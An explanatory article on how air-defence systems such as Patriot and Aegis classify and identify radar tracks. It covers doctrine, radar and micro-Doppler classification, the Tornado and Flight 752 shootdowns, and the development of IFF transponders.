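# How autonomous air-defence systems decide whether a radar-detected object is hostile and a valid target

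## The questions to be answered between detection and engagement

An air-defence system uses radars, computers, launchers and people to find objects in the air and can shoot them down. Two American systems, Patriot and Aegis, have done much of this work automatically for decades. Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army moves by truck, and Aegis controls the radars and weapons of many US Navy warships. Their radars show where an object is and how it moves, but a crew or a computer has to work out from other evidence whose it is and whether anyone may lawfully shoot at it, sometimes in about a minute. Crews have made fatal mistakes. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, and in 2003 a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado strike aircraft over Kuwait as it returned from a mission.

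### One silent aircraft, step by step

Suppose an aircraft appears on the radar of a defended air base, 100 kilometres away and flying towards the base at 250 metres a second. It will arrive in under seven minutes. The battery sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) interrogation, a coded radio signal that a friendly transponder answers with a valid code, and receives no reply.

The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, divides the process into detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation, engagement and an assessment of the result. At detection, the battery has only an echo of possible military interest. As the radar continues to detect the object, the computer joins the successive positions into a track, a record of the object's position, speed, heading and history. The track allows a first attempt at classification, which means deciding what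 kind of object this is. Here the speed rules out a bird or a small drone, but the object could still be a fighter or a business jet. Identification means deciding whose side the object is on. The crew starts with the unanswered IFF question, then consults whatever else is available, such as a flight plan, a report from another unit or the place where the track began.

The Army defines threat evaluation as working out what the object will hit, where and when. The silent aircraft is heading for the base, but an aircraft that meant to land there would be too. Someone must then check the findings against the law of war and the rules of engagement (ROE), the orders that state when, against what and on whose authority a force may fire. The object is a valid target if both allow the force to fire on it.

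Authorisation comes last. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017), the doctrine common to all the US services, separates the authority to assign an identity from "commit authority", which lets a headquarters tell a battery to track and target an object, and from engagement authority, which lets it order or permit the shot. A battery that has received a commit order is not yet allowed to fire. Even where one unit holds both authorities, the doctrine treats the decision to engage as separate, and a senior commander may reserve that decision so that a junior headquarters does not escalate a conflict by accident.

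*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides a naval engagement into 28 functions to see which ones artificial intelligence might support. Identifying the object is seventh on the list and verifying the rules of engagement is twenty-first, while classifying the target and validating it are separate functions. Johnson and colleagues add that in practice the functions overlap and recur. A track that looks like a missile at one moment may look like an aircraft half a minute later, and the answers to later questions then have to change too.

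The Army manual puts nationality under "classification", while the Joint Chiefs use the same word for the friendly or hostile label. Using "classification" for the kind of object and "identification" for its side makes it much easier to see where an engagement went wrong. Military writers also use the term "combat identification", which the Joint Chiefs define as characterising an object accurately enough to support a decision to engage. The Joint Chiefs reissued their doctrine in April 2023, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records that one verb in this definition changed.

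### Four questions whose answers can come apart

Between detection and engagement, a crew has four separate questions to answer: what the object is, whose it is, whether it is attacking, and whether they may fire. They can know the answer to any one of these without knowing the others.

Knowing an aircraft's type does not always reveal which side it belongs to. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that both sides in a regional war may fly the same aircraft, such as Mirages and F-16s. Conversely, a valid IFF reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but not whether it is a fighter or a tanker.

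An aircraft that belongs to an enemy state is not necessarily attacking. It may be an airliner flying in an international air corridor and posing no threat. These corridors stay open to civil aircraft, including those that an adversary operates, until the proper authority closes the route, and the Joint Chiefs tell commanders to make their air-defence plans and ROE consistent with that.

An aircraft can also be known to be an enemy warplane and still be off limits. The ROE may bar a shot across an international boundary, or at a target beyond visual range. The *Multiservice tactical brevity code*, a list of short radio terms, defines "bandit" as an aircraft positively identified as an enemy, but the term does not authorise an engagement. The right of self-defence does not cover every attack either. US units always keep the right to defend themselves against a hostile act or hostile intent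 (an attack, or the threat of an imminent one), and the Joint Chiefs extend that right to other US forces nearby and to anyone else whom the mission's ROE name. On that wording, a battery that sees an aircraft bombing a third party whom the ROE do not name has no permission under self-defence to stop it.

The Tornado was the reverse case, a harmless aircraft that met the criteria. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, describes how a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, coming straight at them. The Patriot computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to its base. The crew interrogated the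 track, got no IFF response, and fired, killing both airmen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and ROE.

The decision to fire was defensible, given that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Such a missile flying towards a radar is an attack by its nature, so the classification more or less settled the questions of intent and permission as well. The only independent check left was an IFF reply, which the aircraft did not send because of a fault its crew did not know about. The British board of inquiry thought that if the air-defence crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the track as its flight path changed.

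### From friend to hostile

During identification, the system attaches a label to the track, called an identity, which other units see on their own displays. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), the American standard for map and screen symbols at the time, defines seven identities. The table gives the ordinary meaning of each and a circumstance in which the silent aircraft might receive it.

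| Identity | Meaning | What might lead to it here |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the track yet | The first seconds after detection |
| Friend | Positive evidence shows that it belongs to one's own side or an ally | A second IFF question gets a valid answer |
| Assumed friend | Behaviour or origin suggests a friend, without proof | It keeps to the published route and height for aircraft returning to the base |
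| Neutral | It supports neither side | Air traffic control matches it to a foreign airline's scheduled flight |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it and the evidence does not settle its side | No IFF reply, no flight plan, nothing else to go on |
| Suspect | The evidence points to an enemy without establishing one | It left its corridor and came from the direction of enemy territory |
| Hostile | It meets the commander's criteria for an enemy | Another radar followed it from take-off at an enemy airfield |

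The joint force commander approves the criteria for each label and what the label means, including how "hostile" relates to permission to engage, and can change both during a campaign. The same label may therefore have different consequences for a crew that moves to another operation.

An IFF system separates objects that reply from objects that don't, and the difficulty lies in classifying the second group, the "unknowns". The Defense Science Board wrote that silence indicates "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile". An aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply, and neither does a civil aircraft that never carried military codes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly-fire casualties for the US Congress, concluded that question-and-answer systems can divide targets into friends and unknowns, but other techniques then have to find the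 foes among the unknowns. It added that most shooters would hesitate to treat a missing reply as grounds to fire.

However, commanders can authorise crews to classify an aircraft without positively identifying it. Under what the Joint Chiefs call procedural identification, a crew assumes that an aircraft is friendly as long as it follows the airspace rules, and may assume that it is hostile if it breaks them and nobody has positively identified it. The silent aircraft could therefore go from unknown to hostile by straying from a corridor, with no new evidence about its owner. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this adds to the risk of misidentification and let the commander decide whether to accept it.

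### What the human must do, and what "autonomous" means

In manual engagement, a person picks out the track, judges it, chooses a weapon and fires. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer evaluates the tracks, ranks the threats and proposes what to shoot, then waits for a person's command. In automatic engagement, the system fires at tracks that meet preset conditions unless a person stops it. Patriot has semi-automatic and automatic modes. According to the US Army manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the system either waits for the operator's command or carries out engagements itself, and the operator can override any automatic engagement decision.

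Automatic mode differs from manual and semi-automatic modes in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the silent aircraft has met the preset conditions while the operator is busy with another track, the system launches a missile only in automatic mode.

A Patriot crew can let the computer identify objects or identify them by hand, regardless of the engagement mode. Aegis ships also have automatic identification. The Joint Chiefs say that automatic identification reduces the crew's workload and saves time in a crowded sky, but can lead to friendly fire, the engagement of civilians, or the accidental protection of an enemy. Automatic identification needs particular attention when combined with semi-automatic engagement, because the system appears to be under human control, but the person who gives the order to fire may be approving a label that no person has examined.

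Some of Patriot's automatic behaviour may have been designed for a different problem. In an account that the Washington think tank CNAS published in 2017, an engineer at one of the main contractors said that the logic of the automatic mode derived from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer controlled the battle. If this one engineer's recollection is right, the logic was first designed for incoming warheads, when there was little need to ask whose they were, and is now used in airspace where friendly aircraft regularly fly.

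The official American definition of "autonomous" covers part of this range. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes systems that an operator supervises. It comes from the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which recognises supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks as a category. Automatic engagement that a person can override is therefore autonomous in this sense, but semi-automatic engagement isn't, however much of the earlier processing is automated.

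Accident reports use "autonomous" in an older sense unrelated to software. Air defenders speak of centralised, decentralised and autonomous operation, and an autonomous battery fights without direction from its headquarters. The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Here the phrase means that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The crew fired after having about a minute to decide, but a reader today could easily take FlightGlobal's (2004) report that the system was "operating in autonomous mode" to mean that the machine fired by itself.

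### Two ways to be wrong

A battery can fire at something it should have left alone, or it can hold fire while an attacker gets through. Air defenders call an attacker that gets through a "leaker".

For any given quality of evidence, reducing the risk of shooting down a friend increases the risk of letting an enemy through. The commander has to decide how certain the crew must be that an aircraft is hostile before they fire. If they need near-certain proof, the silent aircraft will probably survive if it is a friend with a dead transponder, but it will probably also reach the base if it is a bomber. With a low enough standard of proof, it will probably be shot down in either case. The software criteria that classified the Tornado as a missile involved the same trade-off. They were broad so that they would cover every make of anti-radiation missile, but this meant that a descending aircraft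 could also meet them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat, which is persuasive so long as the intelligence about that threat is good.

The Defense Science Board drew the trade-off as a pair of curves. Under the strictest ROE, the force never fires, so it loses no one to friendly fire but many to the enemy. Under the loosest, it fires at everything, and its losses to friendly fire rise sharply. Total losses are lowest somewhere in between, so the board insisted that minimizing casualties and minimizing friendly fire are usually different goals. The Office of Technology Assessment had published much the same picture three years earlier. Both pictures are sketches that aren't based on data, and the board conceded that no commander has such curves available. Both also show only the force's own losses, so they would leave out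 the 290 people killed on the Iranian airliner.

How certain an identification must be before firing depends on whether shooting the wrong aircraft or letting an attacker through would do more harm. The Joint Chiefs accept that during a mass raid by aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to settle for weaker identification and more friendly fire to stop attackers getting through. Short of full-scale war, with airliners overhead and no declared enemy, the balance shifts towards stricter identification. Some serving officers told the Defense Science Board that deciding when to shoot worried them most in these situations.

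Only better evidence eases the conflict. On the board's diagram, improved identification lowers the friendly-fire curve, so a commander can permit more fire at the enemy for the same risk to friends. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss concluded that a single reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented both its classification as a missile and the engagement. Such a reply would not have slowed the battery's response to a real missile.

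## How radar tells what kind of object it has found

An aircraft that never answers an IFF interrogation still reflects radio waves. The radar sends out a burst of radio energy and records the echo. The delay before the echo returns gives the distance, and is about two-thirds of a millisecond for the silent aircraft 100 kilometres from the base. The direction of the beam gives the bearing, and many air-defence radars also measure the angle above the horizon. A computer or an operator has to work out from a series of these echoes whether the object is a goose, an airliner or a missile.

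### From echo to track

The receiver picks up more than aircraft. Its own electronics produce noise, and hills, rain and waves send back echoes too. The computer therefore divides the sky into small cells and reports a detection only where the power in a cell exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, noise produces a stream of false detections. If it is high, the radar misses small or distant objects. For the simplest kind of receiver noise, the probability that noise alone exceeds the threshold in any one cell is

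P = e^(−T)

where T is the threshold divided by the average noise power. With T at 13.8 the probability is one in a million, which sounds safe, but a radar that checks a million cells on every sweep would still report about one non-existent object per sweep. Rain or a rough sea raises the background, so the computer usually estimates it from neighbouring cells and adjusts the threshold to match.

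A single detection gives a position but no heading. When the next sweep produces another detection nearby, the computer joins the two into a provisional track, calculates the object's speed and heading, and predicts where it should be on the next sweep. It then adds an echo to the track if it falls close enough to the prediction, and drops the track if several sweeps pass without one. If the antenna turns once every four seconds, the silent aircraft moves a kilometre between sweeps, and if nothing else is nearby there is little doubt about which echo belongs to it. When two aircraft cross paths, the computer may attach each one's next echo to the other's track. Each track then follows one aircraft but carries the history of the other, along with any identity the crew has given it.

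### Speed, height and echo strength

The silent aircraft is too fast to be a bird or a small drone, but airliners, fighters and cruise missiles can all fly at 250 metres a second. Speeds also overlap among slower objects. *Bending-Aware Spectrogram Correlation for W-Band Quadcopter Detection* notes that small multirotor drones fly slowly enough for ordinary processing to confuse them with birds.

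Height and rate of climb can help identify an object when its speed doesn't. An airliner leaving an airport climbs steadily, while a cruise missile usually stays low and fairly level. But a radar computes height from the object's distance and its angle above the horizon, so the same error in angle causes a larger error in height the further away the object is. An error of a tenth of a degree changes the computed height by about 175 metres at 100 kilometres and about 17 metres at 10 kilometres. The computer calculates climb from the difference between two of these uncertain heights. An aircraft climbing at 10 metres a second gains 40 metres between sweeps four seconds apart, so at long range the computer needs many sweeps to distinguish the climb from the error.

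Engineers express echo strength as a radar cross-section, the cross-sectional area of a metal sphere that would return the same echo. The computer first has to correct for distance, because an object's echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance and is sixteen times fainter at twice the range. *MIMO OFDM-Enabled ISAC for Low-Altitude Non-Cooperative UAV Surveillance* (2026), a survey of systems that combine radar with wireless communication, gives measured values for drones from about −40 to 5 dBsm (decibels relative to one square metre), or from one square centimetre to about three square metres. The value also changes with the angle of view. Echo strength is therefore good for telling an airliner from a small drone, but poor for telling a small drone from a bird. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes that experiments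 have found similar values for small drones and birds.

A classifier can also use how these quantities change over time. In *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer*, Jiang and colleagues collected bearings, distances, heights, closing speeds and echo strengths from real drone and bird tracks and gave the whole sequence to a neural network. The network did better than older methods that used a few simple features of the motion.

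### Doppler shift, rotors and wings

An echo from an approaching object comes back at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent out, and an echo from a receding object at a lower one. The change is the Doppler shift:

f = 2v / λ

Here v is the speed at which the object is closing on the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. The factor of two appears because the motion compresses the wave on the way out and again on the way back. For the silent aircraft and a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the shift is 2 × 250 / 0.1, or 5,000 hertz. The radar can measure this shift in a single look, without waiting to build a track. However, the shift depends only on motion along the line of sight, so an aircraft flying directly across the beam has almost no Doppler shift, however fast it is going.

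Parts of an object may move differently from the whole. A hovering drone has no overall Doppler shift, but its propeller blades move towards the radar on one side and away from it on the other. The additional shifts they produce are called micro-Doppler. *Bending-Aware Spectrogram Correlation* gives the example of a 67-millimetre blade turning 95 times a second, so its tip moves at about 40 metres a second. At a wavelength of 3.19 millimetres, the formula gives a shift of about 25,000 hertz in each direction. At 10 centimetres, the same blade would produce a shift of only 800 hertz. This difference is one reason researchers who study small drones prefer high radar frequencies. Higher frequencies also resolve the shifts in less time, according to the review *Detection and Classification of Multirotor Drones in Radar Sensor Networks*.

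The width of the pattern gives some information about how the drone is built. In an experiment described in *Securing Your Airspace*, Gannon and colleagues doubled the size of a propeller's blades from 17 to 34 centimetres at the same rotation rate, and the Doppler response doubled too. The formula predicts this, because the tip of a blade twice as long moves twice as fast.

Birds produce micro-Doppler by flapping their wings. Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, recorded three models of drone and four species of bird with radars at 24 and 94 gigahertz, and found that the two groups had distinctive patterns at both frequencies. Rotors turn much faster than wings beat. In half a second of the data in *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* (2026), a bird completes four wingbeats, while every type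 of drone completes at least 80 rotor cycles. A radar that has to search the whole sky can spend only a moment on each object, which is a problem because a look much shorter than half a second would still catch several turns of a rotor but might catch less than one wingbeat.

Jet engines also have spinning blades. If a fan has 24 blades and turns 5,000 times a minute, 2,000 blades pass a given point every second, and the radar echo contains faint extra frequencies spaced 2,000 hertz apart. Engine models differ in blade count and speed, so the spacing can indicate which engine it is and which aircraft use it. This works only if the radar beam enters the engine from the front or back, and it may not identify the exact type of aircraft, because several types may share an engine.

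All these patterns are much weaker than the echo from the object's body. *A Classification Recognition Method of UAVs and Birds* (2026) measures the strength of the moving parts' signal separately and notes that the patterns become harder to tell apart as that signal weakens relative to the noise. A radar may therefore be able to follow an object long before it can classify it.

### The range profile of a large object

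An ordinary long-range radar records an aircraft as a single point. A radar that transmits over a wide band of frequencies can separate echoes from different parts of the aircraft, such as the nose, the engines and the tail, because they lie at slightly different distances. The smallest separation it can resolve is

Δr = c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the width of the band. *Physics-Guided Dual-Branch Fusion Model for High-Resolution Range Profile Target Recognition* (2026) uses a radar with a bandwidth of 400 megahertz, which gives 37.5 centimetres. Seen from the front, an Airbus A320, about 38 metres long, would cover about 100 of these steps. A small drone might fit inside one, which is why the method suits large objects.

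Plotting the echo strength at each step gives a range profile, a jagged line that peaks where parts of the object reflect strongly and dips where they don't. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) shows how much a ship's profile changes when the radar views it from another angle. Geometry explains some of the change. At 60 degrees off the nose, the A320's fuselage extends only half as far along the line of sight as it does nose-on, and the wings now account for much of the profile.

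The traditional way to use a profile is to compare it with a database of profiles from known aircraft and pick the closest match, as *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* explains. The database then has to cover many viewing angles for every type. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) reports that trained classifiers do better when they receive an estimate of the viewing angle along with the profile. This held on three datasets, for both single profiles and sequences. A radar can usually estimate this angle because the track already contains the object's heading.

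### From features to class probabilities

The simplest classifier is a list of rules with fixed limits. An engineer might specify that anything faster than 100 metres a second is not a bird or a small drone, and that anything with a large echo climbing steadily away from an airport is probably an airliner. Anyone can read these rules and see why an object received its label. But an object just inside a limit gets a different label from one just outside it, even if the difference is smaller than the radar's measurement error. Wide limits also include the wrong objects, as the Patriot criteria did with the Tornado.

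Statistical classifiers learn the boundaries between types of object from examples. For instance, the nearest-neighbour method finds the recorded objects whose features most resemble those of the new one and gives it the label that most of them share. Researchers still choose the features by hand, such as the width of the micro-Doppler pattern. A neural network can take in the range profile or an image of the micro-Doppler pattern directly. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct labels for thousands of examples and adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors.

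For a new object, the network calculates a score for each class. A standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Suppose the scores for the silent aircraft are 2 for airliner, 1 for fighter and 0 for cruise missile. The formula gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The percentages always add up to 100%, so the network divides all the probability among the classes its designers gave it, even if the object belongs to none of them. The share of such objects that are really airliners may also differ from 67%, so someone has to check the figure against known cases. That check holds only while the mix of aircraft in the sky stays roughly the same.

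### How to read a confusion matrix

Researchers usually report a classifier's errors in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label it can assign. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. *Modular Performance Analysis* presents one for birds and three kinds of drone, including a small quadcopter and a fixed-wing model, with 500 test samples of each at every signal strength. Accuracy over all four classes levels off at 72 to 75% once the signal is more than 25 decibels above the noise, but the classifier correctly labels 99% of birds at 25 decibels. The approximate counts below, calculated from those percentages, condense the matrix into two rows.

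| True object | Samples | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| One of three drone types | 1,500 | 945 to 1,005 | 495 to 555 |

A full confusion matrix would also show which classes were mistaken for which. Most of the errors here were between drone types, most often the quadcopter and the fixed-wing drone, because their micro-Doppler features overlap. When the classifier was limited to the three drone types, its accuracy was about 63%. The overall accuracy of 72 to 75% therefore combines very good separation of birds from drones with rather poor separation of one drone type from another.

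How much a classification error matters depends on what the defender needs to know. An attack may get through if the classifier labels a drone as a bird, and the battery may waste a missile if it labels a bird as a drone. Mistaking one small drone for another may make no difference, unless one carries explosives and the other carries a camera.

The test also used equal numbers of each class, which is rare in a real sky. If a radar tracks 1,000 birds and five drones in a day, a classifier that gets 99% of birds right will still label ten of them as drones. Even if it finds all five real drones, two out of three of its drone reports will be false. Judging how far to trust a drone report therefore means reading down the drone column, then adjusting for how common birds and drones are at that site.

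### From the test set to the open sky

Other recent results look better. The *MIMO OFDM-Enabled ISAC* survey lists a classifier that reached 97.17% accuracy with four classes and 99.50% with five on LSS-FMCWR-1.0, a radar dataset. When smearing blurred the signatures, accuracy stayed above 91%. At 91%, a classifier makes about three times as many errors as at 97.17%, and eighteen times as many as at 99.50%. Another classifier in the survey exceeded 98% in telling drones from birds by combining micro-Doppler with range profiles. Its designers trained and tested it on synthetic echoes computed from three-dimensional models, so the result shows that the features differ in principle but reveals much less about how they look through rain or over a city. Most research on the systems that the survey covers relies mainly on simulation.

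The problem remains with real echoes if the training and test data are too similar. The *Physics-Guided Dual-Branch Fusion Model* uses measured profiles of ten airliner types, from the small CRJ-900 to the Boeing 747, taken from different batches of flights. But all the aircraft followed the same route, so the viewing angles in the test set are almost identical to those in the training set. This makes the test fair for a radar covering one airway but weak for an air-defence battery, since an attacker can come from any direction and the profile depends heavily on the viewing angle.

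Keeping test data separate from training data doesn't fully solve this either. *A Classification Recognition Method of UAVs and Birds* keeps its test samples out of every stage of training, which prevents one common way of inflating a score, but both sets come from the same dataset and the same radar settings. To measure how much performance drops outside the laboratory, researchers would have to run a trained classifier, unchanged, at a new site with different weather, birds and aircraft. None of these results comes from such a test, so the percentages are better treated as upper limits than as forecasts of performance in the field.

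A new site may also bring types of object that the training data never included. This matters a great deal in air defence because an enemy has strong reason to field new types. According to *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025), a survey of networks that recognise radio signals, these networks often assign an unfamiliar class to a familiar one with high probability, so a high probability does not rule out this error.

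One remedy is to let the classifier reject an object. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) has a network convert each signal into a list of numbers, z, and records the average, μ, and the spread, Σ, of those numbers for each known type of drone. The distance of a new signal from type k is

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

If the list has only one number, this measure is that number's distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. The classifier finds the nearest type and accepts it only if the distance is below a limit. The limit is the average distance of that type's own samples plus three standard deviations of those distances. If it rejects the match, the classifier labels the drone unknown and stores the signal so that repeated sightings can later form a new class.

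Suppose that a known drone's measurements on a single feature are normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. The limit is about 2.6 standard deviations from the average, and it would wrongly reject just under 1% of genuine examples. The classifier would reject a new type of drone that measures 130, which is 6 standard deviations from the average, but would mistake one that measures 105 for the known type because it is only 1 standard deviation away. The method can recognise a new type only if the measured features differ enough from those of the known type.

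The *Wireless Signal Recognition* survey reports that another classifier with a reject option detected 95.5% of signals from unknown classes, as long as the signal was stronger than the noise, while correctly labelling 86% of known signals. Both classifiers work on radio transmissions, so they can't identify a drone that transmits nothing. Transmissions are also often cleaner than radar echoes, so these figures may not hold for the echo of an unfamiliar missile.

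### Flight 752: good measurements, wrong direction

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 about three minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected a counterstrike. The unit was an SA-15 (Tor-M1), a Russian-made vehicle with its own search radar, tracking radar and missiles. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published a factual report in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) checks the Iranian account against public evidence and classified intelligence, though its investigators did not have access to the unit's recorders.

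According to the Iranian board, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54 and did not realign it with north, so every bearing on the operator's display was wrong by 105 degrees. The board's earlier report put the error at 107 degrees. Janes (2020), a defence publisher, noted that the earlier report gave the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees in the text but 56 degrees on a map.

The error added 105 degrees to both the aircraft's bearing from the unit and its course. The airport lay to the south-east of the unit, at roughly 135 degrees, so the aircraft appeared at about 240 degrees, in the south-west, towards Iraq. It was flying roughly north-west, at about 315 degrees, but appeared to be flying roughly north-east, at about 60 degrees (315 plus 105, minus 360). An airliner climbing out of Tehran therefore looked on the display like an object coming in from Iraq. The calculated course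 is close to the board's 52 or 56 degrees, so those figures make most sense as the direction in which the aircraft seemed to be flying.

According to the Iranian reports, the operator classified the object as a threat at 06:13:56. By their account, he tried to report it to his coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message never got through. The Canadian investigators could not confirm that he sent it. At 06:14:39 he fired without the permission that his procedures required, and he fired a second missile 30 seconds later. The commander of Iran's missile forces said that the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide, but the board's times show 43 seconds between classification and launch.

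The misalignment rotated the radar picture but did not change the other measurements. Missile experts told the Canadian investigators that it should not have affected how the operator perceived the aircraft's speed or vertical movement. The radar was still tracking something that climbed like an airliner. An airliner can come from Iraq and a cruise missile can come from the south-east, so the false direction was evidence of the object's origin, not its type. But on a night when missiles were expected from the west, the operator seems to have used the direction to decide what the object was.

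It is less clear whether he could have done better with what was on his screen. The Canadian report states that an SA-15 in good condition and properly used should allow an operator to distinguish a cruise missile from a large airliner, but elsewhere that the system cannot easily do so by itself. The first statement would mean that the operator overlooked evidence he had, and the second that he depended on his headquarters, to which his link may have failed. The investigators found that such displays typically show only an icon for an unidentified object, that the operator may not have had easy access to the echo strength, and that nobody outside Iran knows how precisely this unit indicated height. They also thought he may have fixed his attention on an assigned sector that appeared to face Iraq. This type of vehicle carries a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing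 lights in the dark, but Iran has not said which checks he made.

The Government of Canada accepts that a misalignment is likely but doubts Iran's explanation of how it happened. A vehicle that drives 100 metres under its own power does not normally need realigning. The Iranian board also claimed that the unit was on standby until 06:07. If so, it would have missed all nine flights that left the airport that morning before flight 752, the last of which left at 05:39, and nobody would have had much chance to notice the error. The Canadian investigators found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest level of alert was on standby, and thought it had probably been operating for six hours. Any earlier flights it tracked while misaligned would also have appeared in the wrong place, and a headquarters that compared the unit's bearings with its own should have noticed the mismatch. The Canadian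 account fits better with what Iran's commanders said about their readiness that night, but only the unit's recordings could confirm which account is correct.

A more accurate classifier would not have corrected the compass error, but one that relied on climb, echo strength and engine blades might still have recognised an airliner, because those features don't depend on knowing where north is. The type alone would not have shown whose aircraft it was, because Flight 752 was a Boeing 737-800, and Boeing builds the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft on a version of the same airframe. Owners can mark their own aircraft. *μDopplerTag* (2026) proposes tags that give cooperating drones distinctive micro-Doppler signatures, with 43 classes for a network to tell apart.

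The aircraft's motion would not have shown its purpose either. Flight 752 was flying towards the missile unit because Iran had stationed the unit beneath the airport's departure route.

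## How friendly and civil aircraft make themselves known

An airliner and a naval patrol aircraft built on the same airframe return much the same radar echo, so a battery needs information from the aircraft or its owner to tell whose it is. The aircraft transmits some of this information by radio. The rest, such as a flight plan or the limits of a safe corridor, has to reach the battery beforehand.

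### From altered echoes to coded replies

The earliest IFF devices changed the aircraft's radar echo. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), describes British tests in 1937 in which engineers ran an antenna wire along the fuselage and used a rotating cam to open and close a switch in the middle of the wire. This made the echo grow and shrink in a pattern that a radar operator could recognise. The method worked for single aircraft, but in a group the switches would have been out of step and the patterns would have been jumbled. In 1939 the US Navy got a similar effect by rotating metal rods on top of a destroyer, but an enemy could easily have copied this method.

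Engineers then developed the transponder, a radio that picks up a radar pulse and transmits one in return. The first transponders replied on the radar's own frequency. This became impractical as radars began to use more frequencies, so from 1941 designers gave IFF a channel of its own. Interrogators now transmit at 1,030 megahertz and transponders reply at 1,090 megahertz. These frequencies come from a design the US Naval Research Laboratory began in 1942.

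### One interrogation and one reply

Suppose the silent aircraft 100 kilometres from the base does have a working transponder. The battery's interrogator antenna points the same way as the radar's. When the radar detects the aircraft, the interrogator sends two short pulses in that direction, and the gap between them determines what the transponder sends back. Gaps of 3, 5 and 8 microseconds indicate Modes 1, 2 and 3, and the transponder replies with a code number. A gap of 21 microseconds indicates Mode C, and it replies with the aircraft's altitude.

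The transponder replies in all directions, so it doesn't have to locate the interrogator. The reply begins and ends with a framing pulse. Between these are twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹², or 4,096, different codes. People write a code as four digits from 0 to 7, where each digit is the sum of up to three pulses worth 4, 2 and 1. In the code 7654, the 7 uses all three pulses and the 4 uses only one.

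The computer must then work out which track the reply belongs to. As with a radar echo, the antenna's direction gives the bearing and the delay gives the distance, after the computer subtracts the short fixed time the transponder takes to respond. If both match a track, the computer attaches the reply to it.

Identification can go wrong when aircraft fly close together. A beam 3 degrees wide is about 5 kilometres across at a distance of 100 kilometres, so it may cover several aircraft. The framing pulses are 20.3 microseconds apart, which corresponds to about 3 kilometres of distance (the speed of light × 20.3 microseconds ÷ 2). If two aircraft in the beam differ by less than that in their distance from the radar, their replies overlap and the computer may be unable to read either code. If only one of them has a transponder, the computer may assign a friendly aircraft's valid reply to the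 unidentified aircraft beside it.

Antennas also leak some power to the sides, so a nearby aircraft may reply when the antenna is pointing at something else. To prevent this, some interrogators send an extra pulse in every direction except where the antenna is pointing. A transponder that receives the extra pulse more strongly than the interrogation doesn't reply.

### What encryption adds

Modes 1, 2, 3 and C are unencrypted, so anyone with the right equipment can interrogate an aircraft in these modes. A reply proves only that something is transmitting that code. An aircraft that replied to an enemy's interrogation would give away its position.

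Mode 4, which came out of a programme that began in 1954, dealt with both problems. Its interrogation starts with four pulses that synchronise the transponder, followed by up to 32 that carry an encrypted message. The transponder replies only if the message is valid. A correct reply therefore indicates that the aircraft holds the current key, which an enemy should not have.

The keys also created a new problem, because a working transponder could fail to answer its own side if it still held the previous day's key. Mode 4 was part of a military standard called the Mark XII, and in the early 1990s ground crews still changed its keys from printed lists and set them in the transponder mechanically.

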